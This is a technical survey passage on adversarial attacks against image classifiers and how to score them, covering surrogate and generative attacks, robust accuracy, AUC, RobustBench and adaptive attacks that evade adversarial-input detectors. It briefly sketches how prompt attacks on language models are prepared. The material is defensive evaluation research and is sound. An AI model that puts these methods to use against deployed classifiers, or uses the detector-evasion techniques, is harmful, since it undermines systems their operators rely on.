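The same attack can need full access at one stage and none at another. The table describes the basic white-box form of each attack, apart from the query attack:

| Attack | Access to the target beforehand | Data and models to prepare | Access to the target during the attack | Input and work for each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | None | Gradients at every step | An image and its label; tens to hundreds of passes |
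| Query attack | None | None; surrogates help | Scores or labels | An image and its label; dozens to thousands of queries |
| AdvGAN | Gradients throughout training | Training images; a generator and discriminator | None | An image; one pass through the generator |
| Latent search (Song and colleagues) | None | A GAN that covers the classes; an auxiliary classifier | Gradients at every step | An intended class and a random code; many passes through the GAN and target |
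| Guided diffusion (ScoreAG) | None | A diffusion model that covers the classes | Gradients at the guided steps | An intended class, or an image to alter; a full denoising run |

An attacker using PGD needs the target model's weights to compute gradients for every adversarial example, while one using AdvGAN needs them only to train the generator. After training, the AdvGAN attacker can attack new images without the weights, or give the generator to someone who never had access to them. Hiding the weights at that point would not stop the attack, but retraining the target might. The attacker would then need access again to update the generator.

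AdvGAN is still not a black-box attack, but it becomes one if the attacker trains the generator on a surrogate, as Naseer and colleagues and Nakka and Salzmann do. So does PGD if the attacker runs it on a surrogate. In both cases the attacker needs no access to the target at either stage, but does need whatever is required to obtain the surrogate.

"Generative" describes how an attack makes images, while "black-box" describes the attacker's access to the target. Attacks that use generative models exist at all four levels of access. AdvDiff and AdvPP need the target's gradients, Chen and colleagues' attack needs its scores, and Zhao and colleagues' latent search needs only its predicted labels. ACA and APA use a surrogate's gradients and don't query the target.

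Attacks on language models divide in the same way. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can use gradients to guide the search for a prompt. If the developer offers only an online service, the attacker can learn from its replies, or prepare prompts on an open model and test whether they transfer. An attacker can also train one model to write prompts against another. As with AdvGAN, much of the work then happens before the attack. Unlike pixel values, tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't change them in tiny steps along a gradient.

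### A surrogate trained on generated images

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, combine a generative model with ordinary gradient-based attacks. The diffusion model only supplies training data:

1. Give Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a photo of a church", one for each of the target's classes. Make 200,000 images and shrink them to the target's input size.
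2. Train a surrogate on these images, using the class name in each prompt as the label.
3. Submit some of the images to the target, once each, and fine-tune the surrogate on the labels that come back.
4. Run FGSM, iterated FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, and use the resulting images against the target.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 150,000 label queries, untargeted iterated FGSM succeeded 70.79% of the time, compared with 66.78% for PGD, 63.54% for single-step FGSM, and 55.43% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The 98.68% in the paper's abstract comes from a version of the test where the target returns scores. A reader who knows only that the attack is black-box can't tell which figure applies.

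According to the abstract, the method also needs "minimal queries". The attacker makes the 150,000 queries only once, however many images they attack afterwards. A score-based attack that needs 720 queries per image would reach that total after about 208 images, and a label-only attack that needs 10,000 would reach it after 15. These per-image rates come from ImageNet, so the comparison is rough. The hybrid therefore suits an attacker with many images, or one who can query the target now but not later.

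Most of the surrogate's accuracy comes from training on the generated images. Before any queries, it classified 80.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 200,000 queries raised this to 87.9%, compared with about 93% for the target. But attack success peaked within the first five epochs of training on the generated images and then declined while accuracy kept rising, so Shi and colleagues recommend stopping early. An attacker would have to test adversarial examples on the target to know when to stop, which uses more queries.

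The method needs no real training images, but the attacker must know the names of the classes, and the names must describe what the images show. "Frog" and "truck" work well as prompts, but an internal product code would not. The image generator must also be able to produce each class in roughly the style of the images the target classifies. CIFAR-10 is an easy case because its ten classes are animals and vehicles that are common in web photographs.

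Shi and colleagues also trained the target and the surrogate with the same settings, including the optimiser and learning-rate schedule. This is the kind of unstated training information that Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe. The experiments don't show how much sharing these settings helped, and they don't include adversarially trained targets, which are usually much harder to fool with transferred examples.

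Shi and colleagues report that the attack stage takes about 45 minutes on one graphics card. Making the images takes a lot of additional computation. Generating 200,000 images at 50 denoising steps each takes 10 million steps, and each of the seven datasets in the study needed its own set of images.

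## Scoring attacks by accuracy and success rate

Two attacks with the same access to the target can still have success rates that aren't comparable, because papers differ on which images they count. Take a test set of N images x with correct labels y. Let f(x) be the class the model predicts and A(x) the image that attack A makes from x. Then

clean accuracy = (images with f(x) = y) / N

robust accuracy = (images with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) = y) / N

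attack success rate = (images with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) ≠ y) / (images with f(x) = y)

The last formula counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) and *SAIPAS* (2025) both define the rate this way, and *SAIPAS* notes that the rate is also called "fooling rate" and "error rate". *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by all N images.

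Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and 450 of these stay right under attack A:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Success over all images | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Success over initially correct images | 450 / 900 | 50% |

The 55% success rate includes 100 images that the model misclassified without the attack. By that measure, an attack that changes nothing would succeed 10% of the time. Nakka and Salzmann use a different measure, the fooling rate, which also counts changes from one wrong class to another.

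Dividing by the initially correct images makes the denominator depend on the model, so the same success rate can leave different accuracies. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), two ordinary CIFAR-100 networks classify 7,592 and 8,212 test images correctly. An attack with a 50% success rate on both would leave 3,796 and 4,106 images correct. Success rate and robust accuracy can even rank two models in opposite orders, because a model with a lower attack success rate can also have lower robust accuracy. For example, a model with 60% clean accuracy that loses 30% of its correct images ends up at 42%, while one with 90% clean accuracy that loses half ends up at 45%.

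If a paper gives only the accuracy before and after an attack, a reader might estimate the success rate by dividing the drop by the clean accuracy. This estimate is exact only if the attack corrects no misclassified images. In the example, if the attack also corrected 20 of the 100 misclassified images, accuracy would fall to 47% and the estimate would be 47.8%, although the true success rate is 50%. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) checked the estimate on 36 models and 19 attacks and found it 3.09 percentage points too low on average. Their attacks, such as masks and corruptions, don't follow the model's gradient, so they may correct more images by accident than PGD does.

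### The worst case over several attacks

Now suppose attack B, run alone on the same images, leaves 500 correctly classified. Between 50 and 450 images could remain correct under both attacks, depending on how much the two sets of correct images overlap. If 350 do, the worst-case robust accuracy is 35%, well below the accuracy under either attack alone. Evaluators therefore have to record the result for each image, because the combined figure can't be calculated from the two totals.

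The difference is usually smaller in practice because attacks tend to succeed on the same images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a defended CIFAR-10 network with 51.07% accuracy under the strongest single attack and 49.73% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.10%.

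Even a worst case over many attacks is only an upper bound. The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A single δ that changes the prediction proves that an image is vulnerable, but an attack can miss such a δ even when one exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and adding attacks can lower it but never raise it. A certificate, such as the one Song and colleagues' images evaded, gives a lower bound.

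### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If the evaluator chooses a weak attack, the upper bound on robust accuracy may be loose. AutoAttack removes most of that choice by fixing the four attacks and their settings. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on defended models and also fixes the dataset, norm and budget. It lists each model's clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack, and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. Models are ranked by their best known robust accuracy.

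The leading entries are not new. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through all 186 defended models on four of its tracks and found none more recent than 2024. The leaders were:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% (best known) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% (best known) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack) |
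| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack) |

RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues' paper at 44.04% robust accuracy and an ordinarily trained one at 0.0%. The CIFAR-10 leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Attacks succeed on 21.3% of the test images that this network classifies correctly without an attack, or on 26.3% of all test images if the ones it already misclassifies count as successes.

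The "best known" column matters because AutoAttack has missed adversarial examples on several of the listed models:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Under AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leading model | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with an approximate gradient for the added part |
| Neural differential equation block | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images transferred from the network it was built on |
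| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | More restarts |

The first row covers MeanSparse, an operation inserted into an already trained network. It improves the leading model by 1.57 points when measured by AutoAttack, but makes it 0.61 points worse according to the best known figures. The same reversal occurs for the two other MeanSparse models on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 boards. Bunzel, who compares models by AutoAttack accuracy, names MeanSparse models as the most robust on all four tracks. The ImageNet and L2 figures above are his results for MeanSparse models, so they may also be a few points too high. These reversals support the view of RobustBench's maintainers that AutoAttack and adaptive attacks are complementary.

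Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which defences usually lower. Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. Depending on the track, the defended models' accuracy on clean images averaged 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower. When attacks are scored over all images, some of the errors that look like successful attacks are therefore caused by the defence.

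According to Zimmerli and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as models and datasets grow, partly because some attacked images fool people too. An image that now shows something different isn't an adversarial example, but the formula counts it as a model failure because it assumes that every image within the budget keeps its label. The upper-bound argument holds for accuracy as this formula defines it.

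### Accuracy across budgets

When attacks are compared at a single budget, the choice of budget can also determine which one looks better. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) plotted success against L2 distance on CIFAR-10 for the basic iterative attack and its version with momentum. The curves cross shortly before both reach 100%, so researchers could correctly find that momentum helps at a budget below the crossing and hurts at one above it.

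The same happens with defences. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore proposed the area under the accuracy curve, which is robust accuracy averaged over all budgets up to a maximum:

AUAC = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

Take two models whose accuracy falls in straight lines between three measured points:

| Model | ε = 0 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Area up to 8/255 | Area up to 16/255 |
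|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 10% | 75% | 55% |
| Q | 80% | 56% | 36% | 68% | 57% |

P is better at 8/255, the usual budget, but its performance drops sharply at slightly larger budgets, and Q has the larger area. Which of them has the larger area depends on ε_max, so we still have to choose that value. Bouniot and colleagues used two maxima for CIFAR images, 16/255 and 30/255. They judged that perturbations become visible above the first and that people can no longer recognise the class above the second.

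The area under the curve is the average of min(d, ε_max)/ε_max over all images, where d is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image, or 0 if the model already misclassifies it. This holds because an image counts as correct at every budget below d. For example, three images with distances of 0, 4/255 and 12/255 contribute 0, 0.5 and 1 when ε_max is 8/255, for an area of 50%. The true curve can never rise, because a change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so a rise in a measured curve means the search failed for at least one image.

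Cinà, Pintor and colleagues point out that the area under the accuracy curve depends partly on the model's clean accuracy, so comparing areas across different models reveals little about the attacks. Someone choosing between models may well want clean accuracy included, since errors on unmodified images also matter. Wu and colleagues call the area under a success curve "AUC", which is different from the AUC used to evaluate detectors, a measure of how well a detector's scores rank positives above negatives.

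### The lower envelope of many attacks

If one attack is best at small budgets and another at large ones, a fair reference is the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each budget. On a graph of accuracy against budget, this is the lower envelope of all the curves. AttackBench, the comparison of 102 implementations, scored attacks by their distance from such a reference. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) had already used this kind of reference on a larger and more systematic set of attacks.

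The attacks in the set recombine the components of eight known attacks. Each uses one of four losses, one of three ways of weighting the gradient by input feature, one of three norms and one of four optimisers. It may also use a random start, Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution, or both. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm, of which 568 were new in total.

To rank the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues measured the area between each attack's curve and the envelope, which they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. They also let the budget include computing time:

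budget used = ‖δ‖ + θ · T

where T is the time an attack takes and θ says how much the attacker cares about it. With θ = 0 this is the ordinary budget. As θ grows, attacks that need many expensive gradient calculations fall down the ranking.

No single attack matched the whole envelope. Across seven datasets, the ranking depended on the type of data, the norm, the weight given to time, and whether the model was adversarially trained. Four of the datasets describe phishing sites, network traffic or malware, so the rankings probably vary more than they would on images alone. Even on MNIST, though, the best new attacks outperformed the known ones. The best new L2 attack pushed accuracy below 1% with half the change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. In L-infinity, the best new attack needed a change only 8% smaller than the best known attack did, and PGD ranked 49th out of 192.

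The MNIST results also show that a single threshold can be misleading. DeepFool and FAB reduced accuracy sharply at tiny L2 budgets, but accuracy then levelled off just above 1%. They are therefore complete failures when attacks are ranked by the budget needed to get below 1%, even though they are among the better attacks when ranked by area.

At a given budget, the Pareto Ensemble Attack uses the results of whichever single attack does best over the whole set of images. In the example with attacks A and B, it would give an accuracy of 45%, because A alone leaves 450 images correctly classified. AttackBench uses the best attack for each image separately and would give 35%. An envelope of whole curves is therefore not the per-image worst case, and it can overstate robustness even when it includes hundreds of attacks.

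### Counting generated images

All these measures require an original for each attacked image, but Song and colleagues' latent search and AdvDiff generate images from random numbers, so those images have no original. The attack success rate cannot be computed for them because it covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. A curve over budgets cannot be drawn either, because ε measures distance from the original, and without the curve there is no area or envelope.

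Generative attacks that edit a photograph, such as ACA and APA, are easier to score because they start from an original image and so have an ordinary success rate. They have no pixel budget, but success could be plotted against a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which Sheatsley and colleagues mention as a possible replacement for a norm.

For images generated from scratch, papers usually divide the number of successes by the number of images generated. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, defines the success rate for attacks in general as successful adversarial examples divided by all adversarial examples. This works if "adversarial examples" means attempts, but if it means images that already fool the model, the rate is 100% by definition. Some methods, such as AdvPP, discard failures and draw again, so their rate depends on whether the discarded draws count. Human checks don't resolve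 this ambiguity, since Song and colleagues' 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the network.

A paper on such an attack should therefore report at least three numbers: how many draws it made, how many fooled the model, and how many show the intended class according to people. People should label draws that failed to fool the model as well as those that did. A random sample of each is enough. Suppose an attack makes 1,000 draws and 400 fool the model. People confirm the intended label for 900 of the draws, including 300 of the 400:

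| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Confirmed success | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Successes with a confirmed label | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| Model's error rate on confirmed images | 300 / 900 | 33% |

A paper could truthfully report any of these figures as its headline result, or 100% if it keeps only the images that fool the model. Confirmed success comes closest to the attacker's success rate per draw. The error rate on confirmed images is closest to one minus robust accuracy, but it describes typical draws, not the worst case. The model will also misclassify some generated images without any attack, so only the error rate above that baseline can be attributed to the attack.

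The number of draws matters as much as the success rate per draw. If each draw has a 30% confirmed success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent draws gets at least one working image 97% of the time. PGD with random restarts also benefits from repeated attempts, but papers usually state the number of restarts.

### GREAT Score

Generated images can also serve as ordinary test images. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *GREAT Score*, use them to estimate robustness without running any attack. They define a model's global robustness as the average of d, the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction, over every image the world might supply. Apart from the scaling, this is the area under the accuracy curve with no maximum budget. Since nobody can compute it, they average a simpler quantity over images from a generative model:

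g(x) = √(π/2) · max( p_c(x) − p_k(x), 0 )

Here p_c is the model's output for the class c that the generator was given, p_k is the model's highest output for any other class, and √(π/2) is about 1.25. If p_c is 0.8 and p_k is 0.1, the score is 0.88. A misclassified image scores zero.

The method needs one pass through the classifier per image and no gradients. On 500 generated CIFAR-10 images, it was roughly 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack. It also works on services that return scores. Li and colleagues tested six online gender classifiers with generated faces, and all six scored lower on faces with eyeglasses. On the one service where they also ran Square Attack, accuracy was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without.

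The score is not, in general, a certified lower bound on global robustness for images from the chosen generator, although the paper presents it as one. One counterexample is a classifier that outputs 1 for the correct class on one side of its boundary and 0 on the other, paired with a generator whose images all lie 0.01 from that boundary. Every image gets the maximum score of 1.25, yet a change of just over 0.01 is enough to flip every prediction.

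The proof wrongly applies a limit on shifts in the latent code z to a change δ added to the finished image, G(z) + δ. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise limits how fast the average can change when the noise shifts. Here the noise is z, so when every code moves by the same vector v, the average gap between the two outputs falls by at most 0.8 times the length of v. The guarantee therefore covers only a common shift in latent space, on average over the generator's images. It doesn't cover pixel attacks or certify any individual image.

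A second theorem gives the number of images needed for the average to be accurate. With 500 images and 95% confidence, its formula allows an error of 0.80, which is larger than the score of any of the 17 CIFAR-10 models tested (0.11 to 0.58). The formula is looser than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives an error of about 0.08. That is small enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but too large to separate the top two models on RobustBench, which scored 0.51 and 0.53.

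Without a valid certificate, the GREAT Score must be judged by how well it ranks models. Its ranking of the 17 models had a correlation of 0.66 with RobustBench's, where 1 means the same order. Li and colleagues raised this to 0.90 by changing how the classifier turns raw scores into outputs. They tuned the change to match the distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack found, so the higher correlation depends on running an attack. Another way of converting the raw scores gave −0.50 even after tuning, which is closer to the reverse order. One would expect this sensitivity from a measure of confidence. Multiplying a network's raw scores by 100 leaves its adversarial examples unchanged, but it pushes the softmax outputs towards 0 and 1 and raises the GREAT Score of every correctly classified image.

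## Scoring attacks by AUC

Accuracy depends on where a classifier draws the line between its answers. A yes-or-no classifier usually outputs a single score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score means "yes". AUC, the area under the ROC curve, instead measures how well the scores rank the inputs, whatever the threshold. (It is not the area under the accuracy curve.)

AUC is also more informative than accuracy when one class is rare. If 1% of inputs are positive, a classifier that gives every input the same low score is 99% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

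### From scores to a curve

Take three positives with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and seven negatives with scores of 0.85, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.05. At any threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of positives above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives above it. The ROC curve plots the first against the second as the threshold falls:

| Threshold just below | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
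|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.25 | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5/7 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises by a third whenever the threshold passes a positive and moves right by a seventh whenever it passes a negative. Each negative therefore adds a column 1/7 wide to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of positives that score above that negative. The column for 0.85 has a height of 1/3, the next four have a height of 2/3, and the last two have a height of 1:

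AUC = (1/3 + 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1) / 7 = 5/7 ≈ 0.714

Counting pairs also gives the AUC. Three positives and seven negatives make 21 pairs, and the positive scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUC is 15/21, or about 0.71. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half.

An AUC of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, the ranking is worse than random, and at 0 it is completely reversed. Ordinary training rarely gives an AUC below 0.5, but an attacker who knows the correct labels can produce one by lowering the scores of positives and raising those of negatives. The defender can't fix this by swapping the classifier's answers, because the classifier would then get clean inputs wrong.

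### When accuracy falls and AUC doesn't

With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier gets eight of the ten inputs right. Suppose an attack raises the negative at 0.4 to 0.52 and the one at 0.35 to 0.51. Accuracy falls to 6/10, but AUC stays at 15/21 because neither negative has moved above a positive. If the attack instead raises the negatives at 0.06 and 0.05 to 0.2, accuracy stays at 8/10, but AUC falls to 13/21 because both negatives now rank above the positive at 0.1.

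*AdAUC* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an attack that lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. These AUC values match an increase from 15 to 16 correctly ranked pairs out of 21. This would happen in the example above if the attack also lowered the misclassified negative's score from 0.85 to 0.79.

An attack that raises the loss on every input can't increase AUC, because it lowers the scores of positives and raises the scores of negatives, which never corrects a misranked pair. A rise in AUC therefore means that some scores moved in the direction that lowers the loss, perhaps because a step overshot or because the adversarial examples were generated on another model.

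### Attacking the ranking itself

Training a network to keep its AUC under attack requires a loss that measures ranking. Counting correctly ranked pairs gives no useful gradient, so Hou and colleagues use the squared loss (1 − (s⁺ − s⁻))², averaged over all pairs of a positive example with score s⁺ and a negative example with score s⁻. The gradient for each positive then depends on the scores of all the negatives, and vice versa, so computing an update directly would require a pass over the whole dataset.

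The squared loss has a convenient property that removes the pairs. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the average scores of the two classes, and v⁺ and v⁻ their variances. Then

average over pairs of (1 − s⁺ + s⁻)² = (1 − m⁺ + m⁻)² + v⁺ + v⁻

AdAUC adds three trainable numbers to the network. Two of them, a and b, track the class averages, so the variances become averages of (s − a)² and (s − b)². The third, α, tracks the gap between the averages and turns the remaining square into an expression that is linear in the scores. Once a, b and α are fixed, the loss is a sum with one term per input, so PGD can attack each input separately.

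The best values of a and b change once the attacker has moved the inputs. Hou and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty on the size of the input. If the penalty is strong enough to make the attacker's problem concave, the order of the two optimisations no longer matters.

The coupling is less of an obstacle to an attacker facing a fixed classifier than the paper suggests. When scores lie between 0 and 1, lowering a positive's score or raising a negative's never reduces the loss of any pair it belongs to. The attacker can therefore maximize the loss of every pair by working one image at a time, pushing each positive's score as low as its budget allows and each negative's as high. The coupling does matter for updating the network's weights. It also matters to an attacker who can alter only a few inputs, because the scores of the other class determine which changes affect AUC.

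Hou and colleagues tested AdAUC on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two classes and about nine negatives for every positive. The AUCs on clean images and under 20-step PGD were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no attacks | 0.726 | 0.004 | 0.974 | 0.0002 |
| Cross-entropy, adversarial training | 0.683 | 0.432 | 0.955 | 0.882 |
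| AdAUC, adversarial training | 0.753 | 0.528 | 0.985 | 0.932 |

PGD reversed the undefended networks' rankings almost completely. AdAUC improved on ordinary adversarial training in every column, but its AUC of 0.528 on CIFAR-10 is barely better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, its AUC under PGD was 0.407, compared with 0.268 for ordinary adversarial training.

AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, left a higher AUC than 20-step PGD for 17 of the 18 networks in the comparison, probably because it skips images the classifier already gets wrong. Skipping them doesn't affect accuracy, but pushing their scores further would have lowered AUC. An attack designed to minimise accuracy can therefore overstate a model's robustness as measured by AUC.

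### The rare class as a weak point

*DRAUC* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can ruin AUC with a small perturbation budget when one class is rare. The budget limits the squared distance that inputs move, averaged over the dataset, so the attacker can use nearly all of it on a few inputs.

Their example has one positive at 0.99 and 99 negatives at 0.01, and the classifier's score is the input itself. The cheapest attack moves all 100 inputs to 0.0198. The positive moves by 0.9702 and each negative by only 0.0098, so the positive accounts for 99% of the cost. The general formula for the cost is

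p(1 − p)(x⁺ − x⁻)²

where p is the share of positives. It gives 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.98² ≈ 0.0095. (The paper prints 0.009702, which omits the square.) With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same attack would cost 0.24, about 25 times as much.

Dai and colleagues count this as an AUC of 0 because they treat ties as failures. Under the usual convention the AUC is 0.5, but moving the positive slightly further lowers it to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, so someone watching accuracy alone would hardly notice.

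The result depends on a budget shared across images. PGD and AutoAttack give each image its own budget, so the attacker can't take budget from the negatives to move the positive further. DRAUC uses a similar remedy during training, giving each class its own budget.

### Two uses of AUC

A low AUC means the attack worked if the scores come from the classifier under attack. If they come from a separate detector that tries to distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones, a low AUC means the attack goes unnoticed. The two measures can disagree, for example when an attack fools the classifier on every image but leaves noise that the detector always catches.

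You can't tell from the word "detector" in a title which use applies. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), for example, concerns models that look for anomalies in images. These models are the targets, so an adaptive attack that lowers their AUC from 97.7% to 67.1% on one dataset has succeeded. The same holds for the detectors of AI-generated images that Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attack in *RAID*.

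*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC in the first sense. Its attack optimises the text conditioning that guides Stable Diffusion's reconstruction of an X-ray, without changing Stable Diffusion itself. Under this attack, the classifiers' AUCs for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, lower than under FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack.

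The difference in this comparison probably comes more from weak baselines than from diffusion. PGD brought all three of Hou and colleagues' undefended cross-entropy networks below 0.02, so a PGD attack that leaves an ordinary network above 0.39 may have had a very small budget or too few steps.

It is also unclear which images the figures cover. Pal and colleagues describe keeping only successful attacks for later evaluation. With their threshold of 0.5, every positive in that set would score at most 0.5 and every negative would score above 0.5, so the AUC would be exactly 0. The reported values must therefore include unsuccessful attacks or other images, or come from a different classifier than the one attacked.

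### Detectors against attacks that ignore them

AUC lets researchers compare detectors of adversarial inputs without first choosing a threshold. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, prefer it to accuracy because accuracy assumes that the detector's scores are properly calibrated.

The most direct comparison of attack types comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*. They tested several detectors on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. The AUCs for three of the detectors were:

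| Attack | EPSAD | SPAD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Naseer and colleagues' generator | 0.967 | 0.939 | 0.988 |
| TTP, a generator trained for targeted attacks | 0.700 | 0.906 | 0.968 |
| DiffAttack | 0.470 | 0.886 | 0.922 |
| Diff-PGD, which combines PGD with a diffusion model | 0.151 | 0.888 | 0.922 |

All three detectors did worse on the diffusion attacks than on PGD, but by very different amounts. EPSAD's AUC of 0.151 on Diff-PGD means that it usually scored the adversarial images as more natural than real photographs. This may be because EPSAD uses a diffusion model to judge images and Diff-PGD uses one to make them. The scores still carry information, since reversing them would give an AUC of 0.849, but the reversed detector would miss nearly all PGD images.

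Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to generative attacks changing images mostly around edges and prominent objects, rather than evenly. Their method, Perturbation Forgery, trains a detector on artificial noise, made by randomly varying the statistics of FGSM's noise and using a mask to confine the noise to those regions. An ablation supports their explanation. Without the part of the mask that selects edges, AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.523 on DiffAttack but stayed at 0.987 on Naseer and colleagues' generator, whose noise is more evenly spread.

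Stronger attacks can be easier to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 on PGD and 0.972 on AutoAttack, but only 0.880 on single-step FGSM. A weak attack may change the network's internal activity less, and any test images that failed to fool the classifier may look almost like clean ones.

Failed attacks can distort a detector's AUC, so the score should count only attack images that fool the classifier. Otherwise an attacker could make the detector look useless by submitting unchanged photographs.

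### Attacks aimed at the detector

An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) first tried a single loss for both aims, but the search tended to get stuck on images that the detector still caught. Their better version targets the classifier at each step while it is right and the detector once it is wrong. On MNIST, their detection system caught every image from an attack on the classifier alone, but it did worse against this combined attack.

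In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four older kinds of detector on CIFAR-10, using each detector's own score in the attack's loss. The AUCs fell to between 0.006 and 0.030, meaning the detectors almost always scored adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

The paper's own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. Training generates images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier to label, then trains the verifier to label them correctly. An image is suspicious if the verifier assigns low probability to the label the classifier chose. The verifier had an AUC of 0.791 on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks on both networks with a budget of 8/255. In an ablation, removing the adaptive training lowered its AUC from 0.817 to 0.010. Removing the method's other component, which makes the training images resemble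 the target class inside the classifier, raised AUC from 0.791 to 0.832.

Perturbation Forgery appears to do better, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker targets both the classifier and the detector. But the attack had a budget of only 4/255 and gave their losses the same fixed weight. If it also used the study's usual ten steps, this was a fairly weak test. These attacks and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's were all gradient-based, apart from the query attack within AutoAttack, so neither study shows how its detector would perform against a diffusion attack that adapts to it.

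### Detection at a low false-positive rate

A detector has to operate at some threshold, and most of the ROC curve may lie at false-positive rates that nobody would accept. Suppose a service receives a million clean images and 100 adversarial ones a day. A false-positive rate of 5% means 50,000 false alarms a day, so even if the detector catches all 100 attacks, only about one alarm in 500 is real.

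Two detectors with the same AUC can differ completely at low false-positive rates:

| Detector | How the scores are ordered | AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of adversarial images score above all clean ones, and 10% below | 0.90 | 90% |
| B | 10% of clean images score above all adversarial ones, and 90% below | 0.90 | 0% |

To keep false alarms at 1%, detector B's threshold has to lie among its highest-scoring clean images, and no adversarial image scores that high.

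Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results include a real case like B. On SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, their verifier had an AUC of 0.715 under an adaptive attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, with an L2 budget of 3.0. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 2.4% of the adversarial images, less than the 5% that flagging images at random would have caught.

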